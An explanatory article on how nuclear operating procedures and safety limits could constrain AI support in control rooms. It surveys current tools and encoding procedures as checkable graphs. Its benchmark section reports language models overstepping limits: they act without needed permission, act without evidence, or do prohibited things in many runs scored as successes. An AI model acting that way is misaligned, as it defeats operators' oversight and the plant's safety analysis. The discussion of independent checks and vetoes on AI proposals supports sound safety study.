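# Procedures and Safety Conditions as Limits on AI Support in Nuclear and Other Safety-Critical Operations

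## What are operating procedures and safety conditions, and where does AI come in?

The trained and licensed operators who control a nuclear power plant work from written procedures for nearly everything they do. The plant's licence also requires them to keep pressure, temperature, water level and equipment availability within limits. Airline crews and chemical works have similar procedures and limits, usually in less detail. Nuclear companies are now adding AI support, meaning machine-learning software that informs operators, advises them or proposes actions. Much of it uses a language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text, including structured commands that other software can execute.

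One argument is that, to be safe, AI support should follow the same procedures and limits as the people it helps, and those people should be able to review what it does. Whether this is good advice depends heavily on what the procedures and limits contain, and they are more complicated than a checklist and a few limits marked on gauges.

### Normal, abnormal and emergency procedures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides procedures into routine, off-normal and emergency ones in *Operating and Emergency Operating Procedures*, the guidance its staff use to review a plant's plans for its procedures. The NRC also expects a description of the classes of procedure that operators will use in the control room and locally in the plant, since operators do much of their work at equipment such as valves.

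Normal procedures cover start-up, shutdown, changes of power and routine tests. They are long, and the crew knows beforehand which one it needs.

Operators use abnormal procedures when something has gone wrong but the plant is still running, such as when a pump has stopped or an instrument has failed. Each procedure has entry conditions, which are the alarms and readings that show when it applies, but choosing the right procedure is often the hard part. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, discuss large pressurized water reactors, the most common type, in which high-pressure water carries heat from the core to steam generators. These plants have so many abnormal procedures, and the procedures are so complex, that operators under stress can struggle to choose the right one. A late or wrong choice can let an abnormal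 situation grow into an emergency.

Crews use emergency procedures when the reactor has tripped, meaning its control rods have dropped in and stopped the chain reaction, or when it should have tripped but has not. Older emergency procedures were written on the assumption that the crew knew which accident it was facing. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew did not know, and cut back the emergency cooling while the core was losing water. American plants then rewrote these procedures around symptoms, so that a crew can respond to what the instruments show before identifying the accident.

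In the procedures for Westinghouse reactors, the crew follows one procedure for diagnosis and recovery while monitoring a short list of critical safety functions. These include stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core and removing heat through the steam generators. If one of these is seriously threatened, the crew switches to the procedure that restores it.

Westinghouse wrote its guidelines for a generic plant, and each owner has to turn them into procedures for its own plant. Beaver Valley Power Station (1984) described how it would do this for Unit 1, in a package responding to the NRC's requirements after Three Mile Island. Two plants of the same design can therefore have procedures that look alike but contain different numbers. This matters when a vendor describes an AI model as trained on nuclear documents in general.

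### How one step is built

Many American emergency procedures have two columns. The left one holds the action and the expected response; the right one, headed "response not obtained", holds what to do if the plant does not respond as expected. A sample page from Volian (2024), a maker of procedure-writing software, shows the opening of a Westinghouse-style procedure for a reactor trip. The first step is to verify the trip, and the left column lists four signs of it:

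- The lights that show rods at the bottom of the core are on.
- The trip breakers, which cut power to the rod drives, are open.
- The rod position indicators are at zero.
- Neutron flux, the measure of the chain reaction, is decreasing.

If the operator sees all this, the crew moves on to verify that the turbine has tripped too. Otherwise, the crew follows the right column and trips the reactor by hand. If the reactor still does not trip, the crew goes to step 1 of a separate procedure for a reactor that keeps producing power when it should have stopped. This move is called a transfer, and the new procedure has its own steps and transfers.

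The procedure logic, which is the order of steps, conditions and branches, is less linear than the layout suggests. On the same sample page, one note marks the first four steps as immediate actions, which crews learn by heart, and another requires the crew to have the foldout page open. A foldout page lists conditions that the crew keeps watching for at every step. The wording also leaves room for judgement. "Decreasing" has no rate or time attached, but a trained operator knows roughly what a proper decrease looks like after a trip. Software lacks this knowledge unless someone adds it when turning the procedure into a procedure graph, a stored set of linked steps, conditions and plant components.

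### Limits, interlocks and the protection system

Some requirements hold whichever step of a procedure the crew is on. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls them operational limits and conditions, and its guide *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022) covers them together with the procedures. American plants keep theirs in a part of the licence called the technical specifications. "Safety condition" is a convenient term for any such limit or required plant state.

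A safety limit is a value that the plant must never exceed, because beyond it one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material might fail. For example, a typical Westinghouse plant runs at a coolant pressure of about 2,235 pounds per square inch, shuts down automatically at about 2,385 and has its safety limit at 2,735. The gap between the last two numbers allows for instrument errors and for the fact that pressure can keep rising for a moment after the control rods drop.

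A limiting condition for operation requires that stated equipment be available, or that stated values hold, and allows a set time to correct any departure. For instance, if one of the auxiliary feedwater pumps is out of service, the standard specifications for Westinghouse plants allow the owner 72 hours to restore it, after which the crew has to begin shutting down. A plant can therefore lawfully be outside a limiting condition for days, so a software rule for such a condition has to include the time limit.

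Interlocks are fixed rules built into the plant's equipment that block or force an action when a stated condition is met. For example, one interlock keeps the valves to the low-pressure cooling system shut while reactor pressure is higher than that system's pipes can withstand, even if an operator turns the switch to open the valves.

The protection system is independent equipment that shuts down or cools the plant automatically when a reading reaches a set limit. It has its own sensors, often four for each quantity, and acts when two of them show that the limit has been reached, so one broken sensor cannot trigger the system or keep it from acting. However, the system guards against a fairly small number of serious conditions, and a crew can make many bad decisions without coming near any of them.

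### Who may decide what

In an American control room, reactor operators work the controls. A senior reactor operator directs them, usually by reading each procedure step aloud, hearing the operator repeat it and waiting for the operator to report that it is done. A shift manager, who also holds a senior licence, is in charge of the whole plant. Federal rules allow only licence holders and trainees under their supervision to work the controls.

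Control room staff can easily move the plant towards shutdown, but they need progressively more authority to move it the other way or to set a limit aside. A reactor operator who believes the reactor is in danger may trip it at once, without asking. Restarting it requires senior approval and an explanation of why it tripped. Departing from a licence condition in an emergency requires at least a senior operator's approval.

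The shift technical advisor, a post created after the Three Mile Island accident, has engineering training and gives the crew a second opinion on what the plant is doing. In that role, the advisor does not touch the controls. This is probably the closest human counterpart to AI support, but the comparison is useful only to a degree, because the advisor knows the plant, has trained with the crew and can answer when a colleague asks, "Are you sure?"

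### A running example

Suppose that a pressurized water reactor is at full power. In each steam generator, hot water from the reactor passes through tubes and boils a separate body of water around them, and feedwater pumps replace what boils away. A feedwater fault now makes the level in one steam generator fall by 2 percentage points a minute. The alarm comes at 40% and the automatic reactor trip at 20%. All these figures are invented, and real plants differ. The time between alarm and trip is

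(40 − 20) ÷ 2 = 10 minutes.

In those ten minutes the crew has to rule out a faulty level instrument, find the right abnormal procedure and work through it. They might take manual control of the feedwater valve, start a standby pump, reduce power so that less water boils away, or trip the reactor by hand before the protection system does. Timing matters because a quick cut in power makes the indicated level dip at first, as pressure in the steam generator rises and steam bubbles in the water collapse. A power cut that would have been sound with the level at 38% may therefore cause the automatic trip at 23%.

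If the crew does nothing, the protection system trips the reactor and, on most plants of this type, backup pumps start feeding the steam generators. Nobody is hurt, but the plant has an avoidable shutdown and has to rely on backup equipment. This becomes serious mainly if something else has also failed.

### Five degrees of AI support

AI could help with this fault in quite different ways.

| Degree of support | What the software does | With the falling level |
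|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | Returns passages from procedures, licence documents and reports of past events | Brings up the abnormal procedure for a feedwater fault |
| Diagnosing | Infers the state of the plant from its readings | Ranks a stuck valve as likelier than a bad level sensor |
| Recommending | Puts forward an action for the operator to take | Suggests starting the standby pump |
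| Checking a person's action | Compares what the operator is about to do with the procedure and the limits | Warns that a power cut at 23% may cause the trip |
| Carrying out an action | Sends the command to the equipment | Opens the feedwater valve |

A proposal is a single action that software recommends or is about to take, together with the action's target and value. "Start standby feedwater pump B" and "open the valve to 70%" are both proposals. A check is software that accepts or refuses a proposal before it can take effect, and it need not involve AI.

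What changes along the table is how much stands between an error and the plant. A person has to read a poor search result, believe it and act on it before it does any harm. A wrong command from software that controls a valve meets only whatever check the designers put in its way, then the interlocks and the protection system. (Ordinary feedwater controllers have moved valves automatically for decades. They follow fixed control laws that engineers can analyse beforehand, which is why they do not count as AI support.)

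The boundaries are less clear than a table suggests. Cho and Lee describe a diagnostic display for a commercial plant's control system that shows several candidate diagnoses, each with a confidence level. The operator can look up the variables behind a candidate, how well the readings fit the entry conditions of the matching abnormal procedure, whether an instrument may be faulty and how much time remains before a trip. The design leaves the decision to the operator, but showing one procedure's number in a yellow panel at the top, with a few minutes left before a trip, comes close to recommending it. Cho and Lee acknowledge obstacles to using such diagnosis in plants: models can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data, faulty instruments can mislead them, and they may do worse on a real plant than on the simulator that supplied the data. They present an interface design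 and do not claim that it has improved anyone's decisions.

### What plants use in late 2026

Finding documents is the use of AI that has spread. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon (2026), a Californian company, announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available across the North American nuclear fleet. It had developed the tool with the research institute EPRI, the Nuclear Energy Institute (a trade association) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American plants share operating experience. The company's founder, Trey Lauderdale, said in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that the aim was to help workers do more without ever replacing them.

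NIVA has two parts, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). One uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The other searches reports of past events by meaning as well as by keyword. Answers cite their source records, so users can check whether the originals support them. This is especially important in plants because they revise their procedures, and a passage from last year's revision can be well written and relevant but wrong.

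None of these accounts describes a connection between NIVA and plant controls. In October 2026, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum stated explicitly that the language models from Atomic Canyon and from Nuclearn, another supplier, "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations" (quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI*, 2026). According to the same report, nearly the whole fleet of 94 American reactors has received an offer to integrate AI "into its operations", and most have accepted. The two statements are consistent only if "operations" in the second means running a nuclear company, which Spectrum describes as mostly paperwork. Burkett (2025), in *AI at work*, similarly describes the operating company Southern Nuclear, where employees have built AI tools for tasks such as maintenance and the review of plant performance.

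Some plants already use AI for diagnosis, though the evidence comes from a seller. In July, Nuclearn (2026) launched a product that combines sensor readings with work orders, condition reports and procedures to help staff judge equipment alarms. The company says the product is already live at several plants and has significantly improved response time, but it gives no figures. Its use at working plants is in slight tension with Spectrum's "anywhere near". The product takes its readings from the plant historian, a database of past and current sensor values, and this access does not let it move a valve. But staff act on its diagnoses of real alarms.

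A related tool forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors, which are limits on how hard operators may run the fuel. Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* credits it to Blue Wave AI Labs, working with the reactor operators Constellation and Southern Nuclear. The tool already estimates how close a plant will come to a safety condition, but it does not change the limit itself. Work at Argonne National Laboratory is at an earlier stage. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes research there that combines an existing diagnostic program with generative AI to explain faults to operators in clear language.

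AI that recommends actions is mostly still planned. A troubleshooting assistant for NIVA, meant to guide users through technical questions, was still in development at the launch, with a pilot due later in 2026. In October, Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators, announced a partnership. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026) lists "AI-assisted operator decision support" among the things Nuclearn intends to build with simulator access and data. Cho and Lee mention software that checks an operator's action as one established line of research, but neither company's launch announcement includes it.

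The clearest American case of AI that carries out actions is PROMETHEUS, a demonstration project in which Idaho National Laboratory is planning an autonomous, AI-driven reactor. POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* (2026) reported that the laboratory brought in the chip maker NVIDIA in February 2026. The partners' work ranges from reactor design and licensing to operations, and they are to train AI models on government supercomputers and validate them against data from the laboratory's own facilities.

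## Why should AI support stay within procedures and safety conditions?

Park, McComb and colleagues (2026) write in *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures* that AI support in nuclear operations "should be constrained by procedure logic and safety conditions ...". They draw this conclusion from two earlier designs. A computerized operator support system (COSS) diagnoses faults and advises on recovery but leaves the decision to the operator. The concealed intelligent assistant (CIA) checks an operator's intended action against the procedure and intervenes if the action looks wrong.

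The two designs illustrate the principle, but they are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Park and colleagues report no test from either study that compares AI held to procedures with AI free of them. The CIA checks people's actions, so applying its lesson to an AI's actions is an analogy. Park and colleagues' own prototype does not supply the missing evidence, because they say they have not measured how well their AI follows procedures or whether it improves safety margins.

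The principle therefore needs an argument of its own. A reasonable one has four premises:

- Language models sometimes produce steps that look right but are wrong.
- Nobody can verify a language model's behaviour in advance in the way that engineers verify fixed logic.
- Procedures and limits carry the plant's safety analysis, so an action outside them may put the plant in a condition that nobody has analysed.
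- Operators remain answerable for what the plant does, even when software suggested it.

If these claims are true, a safeguard separate from the model should enforce the procedures and limits before the model's proposals reach the plant. Operators should be able to see what the safeguard did.

### How often do language models depart from procedures?

In the example of the falling steam generator level, a plausible wrong step would be to reduce power quickly at 23%. The procedure allows this, but it could cause the trip that the crew is trying to avoid.

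Some of the most detailed recent measurements of such errors come from healthcare administration. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on helping patients obtain care. Each model worked through 47 simulated cases three times. It had to reach the right result, such as getting the right insurer to pay for a walker, while following the rules, such as obtaining the patient's consent before sending records to a clinic.

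Of the 1,974 runs, 921 reached the right result, but 254 of those (28%) broke at least one rule. In 164 of the 254, the model lacked a permission it needed, in 126 it acted or wrote without evidence, and in 88 it did something the case prohibited (some runs fall into more than one group). Claude Opus 5 got the right result in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking a rule in 52.5%.

These figures probably overstate how often a model would break a procedure it had been given, because the models had general guides to the work but could not see the permission rules. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a verified route through each case, the share of fully correct runs rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. A sound procedure removed most of the errors, which is good evidence for the principle, although it comes from another field. The remaining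 failure rates of 8.5% and 2.8% are still far too high for a control room.

Other tests do use written operating procedures. *One Step at a Time* (2026) reports results from SOP-Bench, a set of more than 2,000 tasks based on procedures that experts wrote for businesses such as logistics and finance. Claude 4 Opus succeeded at 72.4% of the tasks, and the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet at only 63.3%. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows that an upgrade may not follow procedures better. The best results also ranged from 57% to 100% depending on the line of business, so an average is a poor guide to how a model would do with one plant's procedures.

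Judging a model by its results can hide many violations. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, a test in which models deal with simulated customers, and found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs counted as successes.

Researchers disagree about which errors are most common. *AgentLTL* (2026) attributes most violations to the order of steps, whereas *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) found wrong order to be the rarest failure, at 0.6–4.4%, and treats the problem as solved. The results in *MANTRA* (2026) may explain part of the difference. Six models attempted 285 tasks five times each, and none achieved very high compliance with the procedures. Missing actions accounted for 76% of the 10,895 failed checks. These included actions named in rules about order. For example, the rule "verify the trip before starting the pump" fails if nobody verifies the trip. One test may count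 that as an ordering error and another as an omission.

Software that checks an AI's proposals by accepting or refusing them cannot catch a step the AI leaves out unless it also tracks which steps the procedure requires.

None of these tests used a nuclear procedure. The closest to plant engineering is *PS-HalluBench* (2026), which tested ten models on 200 questions about electrical power systems. They answered 39.35% correctly and did particularly badly at verifying constraints. The questions target known weaknesses, and the models worked without numerical solvers, so the score does not estimate everyday performance. But it is a good reason not to let a language model judge for itself whether its action stays within a limit.

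Even a small error rate matters in a long procedure. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it completes 30 steps without a mistake is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

It would make at least one mistake in about a quarter of its attempts.

### Why testing the model is not enough

Engineers can test some fixed logic completely. For example, a protection system may be designed to act when at least two of its four sensors show that a limit has been reached. Each sensor either shows this or does not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and a technician can try them all. The system should act in 11 of them and stay idle in the other five. Most plant software is more complicated than this, but engineers can still write down what it should do and analyse whether it does it.

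Nobody can test a language model on every combination of text and readings it might receive, so testing gives only statistical assurance. If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a plant would need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like the ones tested.

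Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, that testing alone cannot provide the assurance that safety-critical uses need when language models act through tools, because designers cannot list all the ways such a system might fail.

Repeated runs of the same case can also give different results. Claude Opus 5 passed 52.5% of its runs in Vasudevan and colleagues' test, but it passed all three runs in only 27.7% of cases. A crew that had watched a model handle a feedwater fault correctly would have limited reason to expect it to do so again.

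The usual response is to verify the check instead of the model. A check can consist of fixed logic small enough for engineers to analyse, and it works the same way however the model arrived at its proposal. However, Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can cover every kind of safety, because the necessary information arrives at different times. For the power cut at 23%, the procedure shows whether the action is allowed. Current readings show whether the plant is in the condition that the procedure assumes. Whether the level will dip below 20% depends on how the plant responds as power falls. An action can therefore be within the procedure and still be unsafe at that moment. Theirs is a position paper, and they acknowledge that estimating the reliability of each layer is an open problem.

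### What procedures and limits carry

Before a plant operates, analysts work out what would happen in a range of faults and accidents. Their results depend on assumptions about the plant, such as its starting pressure and which pumps are available, and about what the crew will do and how quickly. The limits and procedures exist largely to keep those assumptions true.

Probabilistic risk assessment adds an estimate of how likely each accident is. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) traces the method to WASH-1400, a study that estimated the probabilities of core damage, of a radioactive release and of illness or death among the public. The study had large gaps, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979. The Three Mile Island accident followed, and it was of a type that WASH-1400 had rated among the most probable. The accident revived the method and showed that analysts had to include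 human error, as well as equipment, when estimating a plant's risk.

An invented calculation shows how AI support enters into this. Suppose a feedwater fault occurs once in ten years, the crew mishandles it one time in 100, and the backup pumps then fail one time in 1,000. The expected frequency of all three together is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000001 per year,

or once in a million years. The figure of one in 100 is for a trained crew using a particular procedure. If AI persuades the crew to improvise, that figure no longer applies, and the analysts have nothing to put in its place. The improvised action might be perfectly safe, but nobody has shown that it is.

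AI that stays within the procedure also changes the figure, since it might help the crew find a fault sooner or make them less attentive. Analysts therefore still have to reassess the risk, but they have less to reassess than if the AI went outside the procedure.

The safety analysis gives a stronger reason to enforce safety limits than to enforce every procedural step. Exceeding a safety limit takes the plant beyond what its licence allows, but doing two steps in a different order may make no difference. Some procedures are also wrong, and a strict check would then make the AI follow the mistake.

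### Who answers for the plant

Licensed operators control American reactors today. Xingang Zhao, a specialist quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), says AI can help them make decisions but expects that the industry will not let it take control of reactors.

AI support should be reviewable mainly because an operator can hardly answer for a recommendation without seeing what it was based on. The model's own explanation is not enough for a review. Park and colleagues store their model's explanations but do not treat them as a true account of how it selected an action. They rely instead on the procedure step, the result of the check, and the plant state before and after the action.

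Human review also has weaknesses. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) point out that formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, has limits when applied to AI. Organisations therefore often rely on people to oversee it. The nuclear industry has long regarded its workers as an essential safety system, but Verma and Williams warn that AI could add to their workload and erode their skills. If that happens, operators will still be formally accountable but less able to notice a bad proposal.

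### Keeping AI out of operational decisions

One can accept all four premises and conclude that AI should have no part in operational decisions. Trey Lauderdale, the chief executive of Atomic Canyon, took roughly this position while his company was introducing its document search at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. In The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), he said there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now". The plant still expected a large benefit from the search. Zawalick, who spoke for the plant, estimated that its staff were spending about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures.

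Lauderdale's "right now" suggests the position could change, and informing a decision is already hard to separate from making it. Axios describes the purpose of NIVA, the company's later tool, as "more informed decision-making and problem-solving". If a search brings up the wrong procedure during the ten minutes between alarm and trip, it can mislead the crew as badly as a wrong recommendation. The AI's output therefore needs review even when the AI has no access to the controls.

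The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objects to AI at an earlier stage, during licensing. *Fission for Algorithms*, by Guerra and Khlaaf, criticises American efforts to speed up nuclear approvals, including a 2025 executive order that sets an 18-month limit for final decisions on new reactors. In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the institute calls on the federal government to ban generative AI from permitting. It cites language models' error rates and their tendency to overgeneralise scientific conclusions, and argues that even minute errors can compromise safety thresholds.

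Reviewers of a licence application have months to find a mistake, while an operating crew may have minutes, but only the plant has interlocks and a protection system to limit the harm. The criticism of using AI in licensing still matters for operation, because a check enforces whatever limit it is given. If a language model put an error into the safety analysis behind a limit, the check would enforce the wrong limit every time. Interlocks with settings from the same analysis might be wrong too. The case for keeping AI within limits therefore assumes that people have prepared those limits carefully.

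Khlaaf has also criticised plans to use AI in plant operation. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reported on a US Department of Energy scientist's presentation at an IAEA symposium, under a headline about AI replacing humans in power plants. In AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, Khlaaf calls the claims on the slides "quite concerning" and objects to "the elimination of human intervention". Supporters of constrained AI would mostly agree with her. Her objection leaves open whether an AI adviser is acceptable if its advice is checked and an operator makes the decisions.

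Excluding AI that would carry out actions in existing plants seems the better policy for now, since crews and conventional controllers already do that work. The case for excluding AI that only warns is less convincing. If software wrongly warns an operator against cutting power, the operator usually loses a few seconds and some trust in the software, whereas a correct warning could prevent a trip.

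### Supervised autonomy where there is no crew

Some proposed reactors would have no crew on site for an AI to advise. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed by the authors' employer, MSBAI, for several kinds of engineering and operations, including running a transportable microreactor of about 100 kilowatts. The reactor would have to handle routine operation itself, while a person supervised it remotely, possibly over a poor communication link, and could shut it down.

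The reactor's power depends on rotating drums that reflect neutrons on one side and absorb them on the other. In the design, machine-learning models propose and rank drum movements. Another layer compares the models' predictions with live readings and lowers a proposal's rank if the two differ too much. The decision then depends on a physics calculation that engineers have validated for a stated range of conditions. The calculation covers about 100 variations of the proposed action and can block it. A high ranking cannot make up for breaking a temperature or reactivity limit. If the reactor leaves the validated range, a conventional protective system takes over and the software alerts the supervisor.

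GURU's other applications show why an absolute veto is useful. In simulations of aircraft teams, the software treated the distance between aircraft as one factor to weigh against others. Further training raised the share of successful simulations from 56.1% to 69.5%, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%. In another application, a model that chooses settings for airflow simulations reported a confidence of 0.90 in a case that the physics solver then showed to be a failure.

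For the microreactor, GURU keeps the safety conditions but does not require a person to approve each action, and it checks actions against physical limits instead of the steps of a written procedure. It therefore challenges only part of the principle. It makes sense to hold AI to safety conditions with or without a crew, and to procedure steps mainly where a crew is working through the same steps.

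The evidence for the reactor design is still weak. Grosvenor and colleagues call the physics veto a research target. They have run a simplified controller in simulation and compared their neutron calculations with experiments. For the HTR-10 test reactor, the calculated multiplication factor, which is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the previous one, was within 0.0006 of the measured value. This agreement supports the physics calculations but does not test whether the veto would stop a harmful action.

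Remote supervision also requires hazardous transfers of control between AI and people, which a crew working step by step largely avoids. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, distinguish five levels of automation, from manual control to full autonomy, and rule out full autonomy for nuclear plants. They regard the transfer of control as a major hazard at the levels just below it. At Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, an incomplete transfer of control rods from automatic to manual control let power rise rapidly within about 40 seconds. A distant supervisor who has not been following the reactor closely would find such a transfer even harder. GURU sensibly hands control to the conventional protective system first, but the supervisor may still have to take over eventually.

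### What AI adds to a computerised procedure

When AI has to follow a known procedure with clear numerical conditions, a language model adds little and can make mistakes that ordinary software does not. Many developers can already build computerised procedures without AI. Such software displays the current step, keeps the crew's place, shows the relevant readings and can evaluate conditions. Some versions also operate equipment.

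But procedures leave many decisions to the crew. A computerised procedure for a feedwater fault is useful once the crew has chosen it, and choosing is often the hard part. AI could help the crew choose by ranking a stuck valve as more likely than a bad sensor. Later, a step may call for reducing power but leave the crew to decide how quickly.

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) gives an example of advice at this level of detail. An assistant based on GPT-4o advised on taking a testbed from idle to power generation. It recommended changes of 5% with 30-second holds, listed the temperatures to watch and asked for more information when the situation was ambiguous. This advice could fit within a procedure that allowed a gradual power increase. The test shows that a model can give such advice, but one scenario is not enough to show that it improves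 an operator's decisions.

AI support can also account for the operator. *NuHF Claw* (2026) combines a map of the procedure with a running computer model of how an operator perceives and thinks, and uses them to estimate the chance of human error as work proceeds. Computerised procedures normally show each step the same way to everyone, whereas this prototype models one operator at a time. Its developers say it still needs extensive testing. Earlier work by Park and colleagues links emergency procedures to reports of past incidents, so that an adviser can bring up relevant experience alongside a step.

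Some of these benefits do not require a language model. A conventional plant simulation could predict the dip in level after a power cut, and engineers would find it easier to verify. A plant considering AI support should therefore compare it with the best ordinary software it could buy, because comparing it only with paper procedures would credit the AI with gains that simpler tools can provide.

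## How does a written procedure become a rule that software can check?

Engineers put procedures on screens decades before language models existed. Chang, Kang and colleagues (1995) developed a computer aid that gave nuclear operators guidelines suited to the plant's current mode of operation. Later systems, known as computer-based procedures, are mostly meant to fix the problems with paper ones. Le Blanc, Oxstrand and Joe (2015) list several in *Requirements for Control Room Computer-Based Procedures for use in Hybrid Control Rooms*. Operators miss steps when they return to a procedure after an interruption, and they have to flip between long documents in which only a few pages apply.

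The engineering association IEEE sorts computerized procedure systems into three types. The first type only displays the procedure's text. The second also uses plant data to evaluate the logic of a step, and the third can also run a sequence of actions when the operator orders it. Software that checks an AI's proposals must at least be able to evaluate a step's logic, as the second type does.

*Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors* (Ulrich, Folk and colleagues) reports that only one US commercial plant uses a digital procedure, but gives no source for the figure. Most of the procedures that AI support would have to follow are therefore probably still documents written for people, and someone has to convert them into a form that software can check.

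### From a sentence to a list of permitted actions

In the slides presenting their work, Park and colleagues include a short step from a feedwater procedure. At step 2.3, the operator checks whether feedwater flow has been restored. If it has, the procedure ends; otherwise, the operator goes to step 3.1.

Converting Step 2.3 into a rule starts with splitting its text into units. This is easy here because the step contains one check and two possible moves, but in longer steps the size of the units matters. Park and colleagues chose units between a single mouse click and a whole step, such as starting a pump, adjusting a valve or selecting a branch. Rules about single clicks would be hard for a reviewer to interpret, and rules about whole steps would be too coarse, because one step can contain several actions and only some of them may be acceptable at a given moment.

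The next task is to identify the conditions, actions and components in each unit. Park and colleagues use a procedure graph in which some nodes stand for steps, some for conditions and other logic, and some for plant items such as controls, indicators and alarms. Step 2.3 has one condition, "feedwater flow restored", and one plant item, the flow indicator.

The condition is the difficult part. Software cannot evaluate "restored" until someone decides which instrument to read, what value is high enough and how long the flow has to stay there. An engineer might write:

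restored = flow has been at least 95% of the required flow for the past 60 seconds.

Both numbers are invented, and the sentence in the procedure contains neither of them.

The engineer then connects the five nodes with four links. Step 2.3 links to its condition, and the condition links to the flow indicator. A link labelled TRUE runs from the condition to the end of the procedure, and a link labelled FALSE runs from the condition to step 3.1.

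From these links, software can derive what is permitted:

permitted(*s*, *x*) = the actions that belong to step *s* and whose conditions hold in plant state *x*.

Two actions belong to step 2.3: ending the procedure and going to step 3.1. The plant state decides between them.

| Feedwater flow, as a share of the required flow | Restored? | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| 98% for two minutes | Yes | End the procedure |
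| 60% for two minutes | No | Go to step 3.1 |
| 98%, but only for the last ten seconds | No | Go to step 3.1 |
| 98% on one sensor and 60% on another | Unknown | Neither |

The last two rows show what the conversion added. When flow has been back for only ten seconds, an operator would probably wait another minute before deciding, but the rule sends the crew directly to step 3.1. When the sensors disagree, an operator would look for other evidence, such as whether the steam generator level is recovering. The written step includes neither waiting nor an answer other than yes or no. Whoever encodes the step has to add both or accept that the software will sometimes behave worse than a sensible person reading the same step.

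### What resists encoding

A vague word such as "restored" may have been chosen deliberately so that the crew could use their judgement, since a flow that is adequate at half power is inadequate at full power. A fixed threshold removes that judgement. Choosing a threshold is also a decision about how to run the plant, so someone with authority over the procedures should approve it rather than leaving it to a programmer alone.

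Some instructions apply continuously, such as those on the foldout page of an emergency procedure. An engineer could link each of these conditions to each step, but a procedure with 40 steps and six such conditions would then need

40 × 6 = 240

extra links, and forgetting one would leave a step at which the software did not watch for that condition. It is better to keep these conditions in a separate list that the software evaluates whenever new readings arrive, whichever step is under way.

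Crews also run procedures in parallel. Le Blanc and colleagues give the example of a control room that isolates part of a system while workers elsewhere in the plant are about to carry out a procedure on the same equipment. Software that tracks both procedures can warn of the conflict. Deciding what an AI may do in such a case is harder. Suppose that one procedure calls for more feedwater to a steam generator and another calls for isolating that generator because a tube is leaking. If the software permits any action that either procedure allows, the AI can undo its own actions, but if it permits only actions that both allow, the AI may be unable to act. The plant therefore needs an order of priority for the procedures. Westinghouse's emergency procedures rank threats to critical safety functions, but two abnormal procedures may have no such ranking.

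Revisions to the procedure cause problems long after the first conversion. If a new edition inserts a step before 3.1, the old step 3.1 becomes 3.2, and the link from step 2.3 has to point to 3.2 instead. Other changes are harder to spot. For example, an engineer could lower the threshold for "restored" from 95% to 90% without changing the sentence that operators read.

At Idaho National Laboratory, Ulrich and colleagues converted three paper procedures into digital form for DOME, a test bed for small experimental reactors. Even when the paper version was clear, the writers had to choose how to group steps, represent branches and record the operator's input. The laboratory's process for approving changes, like most, was suited to visible changes in a document, and a change to the branching logic might not appear there.

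Writers of digital procedures may also be tempted to reuse blocks of steps in many procedures. This saves work and keeps the procedures consistent, but a single edit to a block can then alter procedures that nobody meant to change. Ulrich and colleagues recommend keeping a readable, fixed version of each procedure beside the one the software runs, so that reviewers can see changes to the logic as well as the words. They also drafted a guide that limits which digital features procedure writers may use. This seems sensible, because reviewers have to understand each feature that is added.

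### Linking steps to equipment and past events

Choosing the right procedure is often the hard part, so *SOPRAG* (2026), which covers industrial operating procedures in general, describes separate graphs for choosing a procedure and for following it. An entity graph links equipment and alarm codes to the procedures that govern them. A causal graph links what the operator observes to possible causes, and each cause to the procedure that deals with it. A flow graph holds the order of steps within each procedure. In the example of the falling steam generator level, the causal graph would help to distinguish a stuck valve from a bad sensor, and the flow graph would be used only after a procedure had been chosen.

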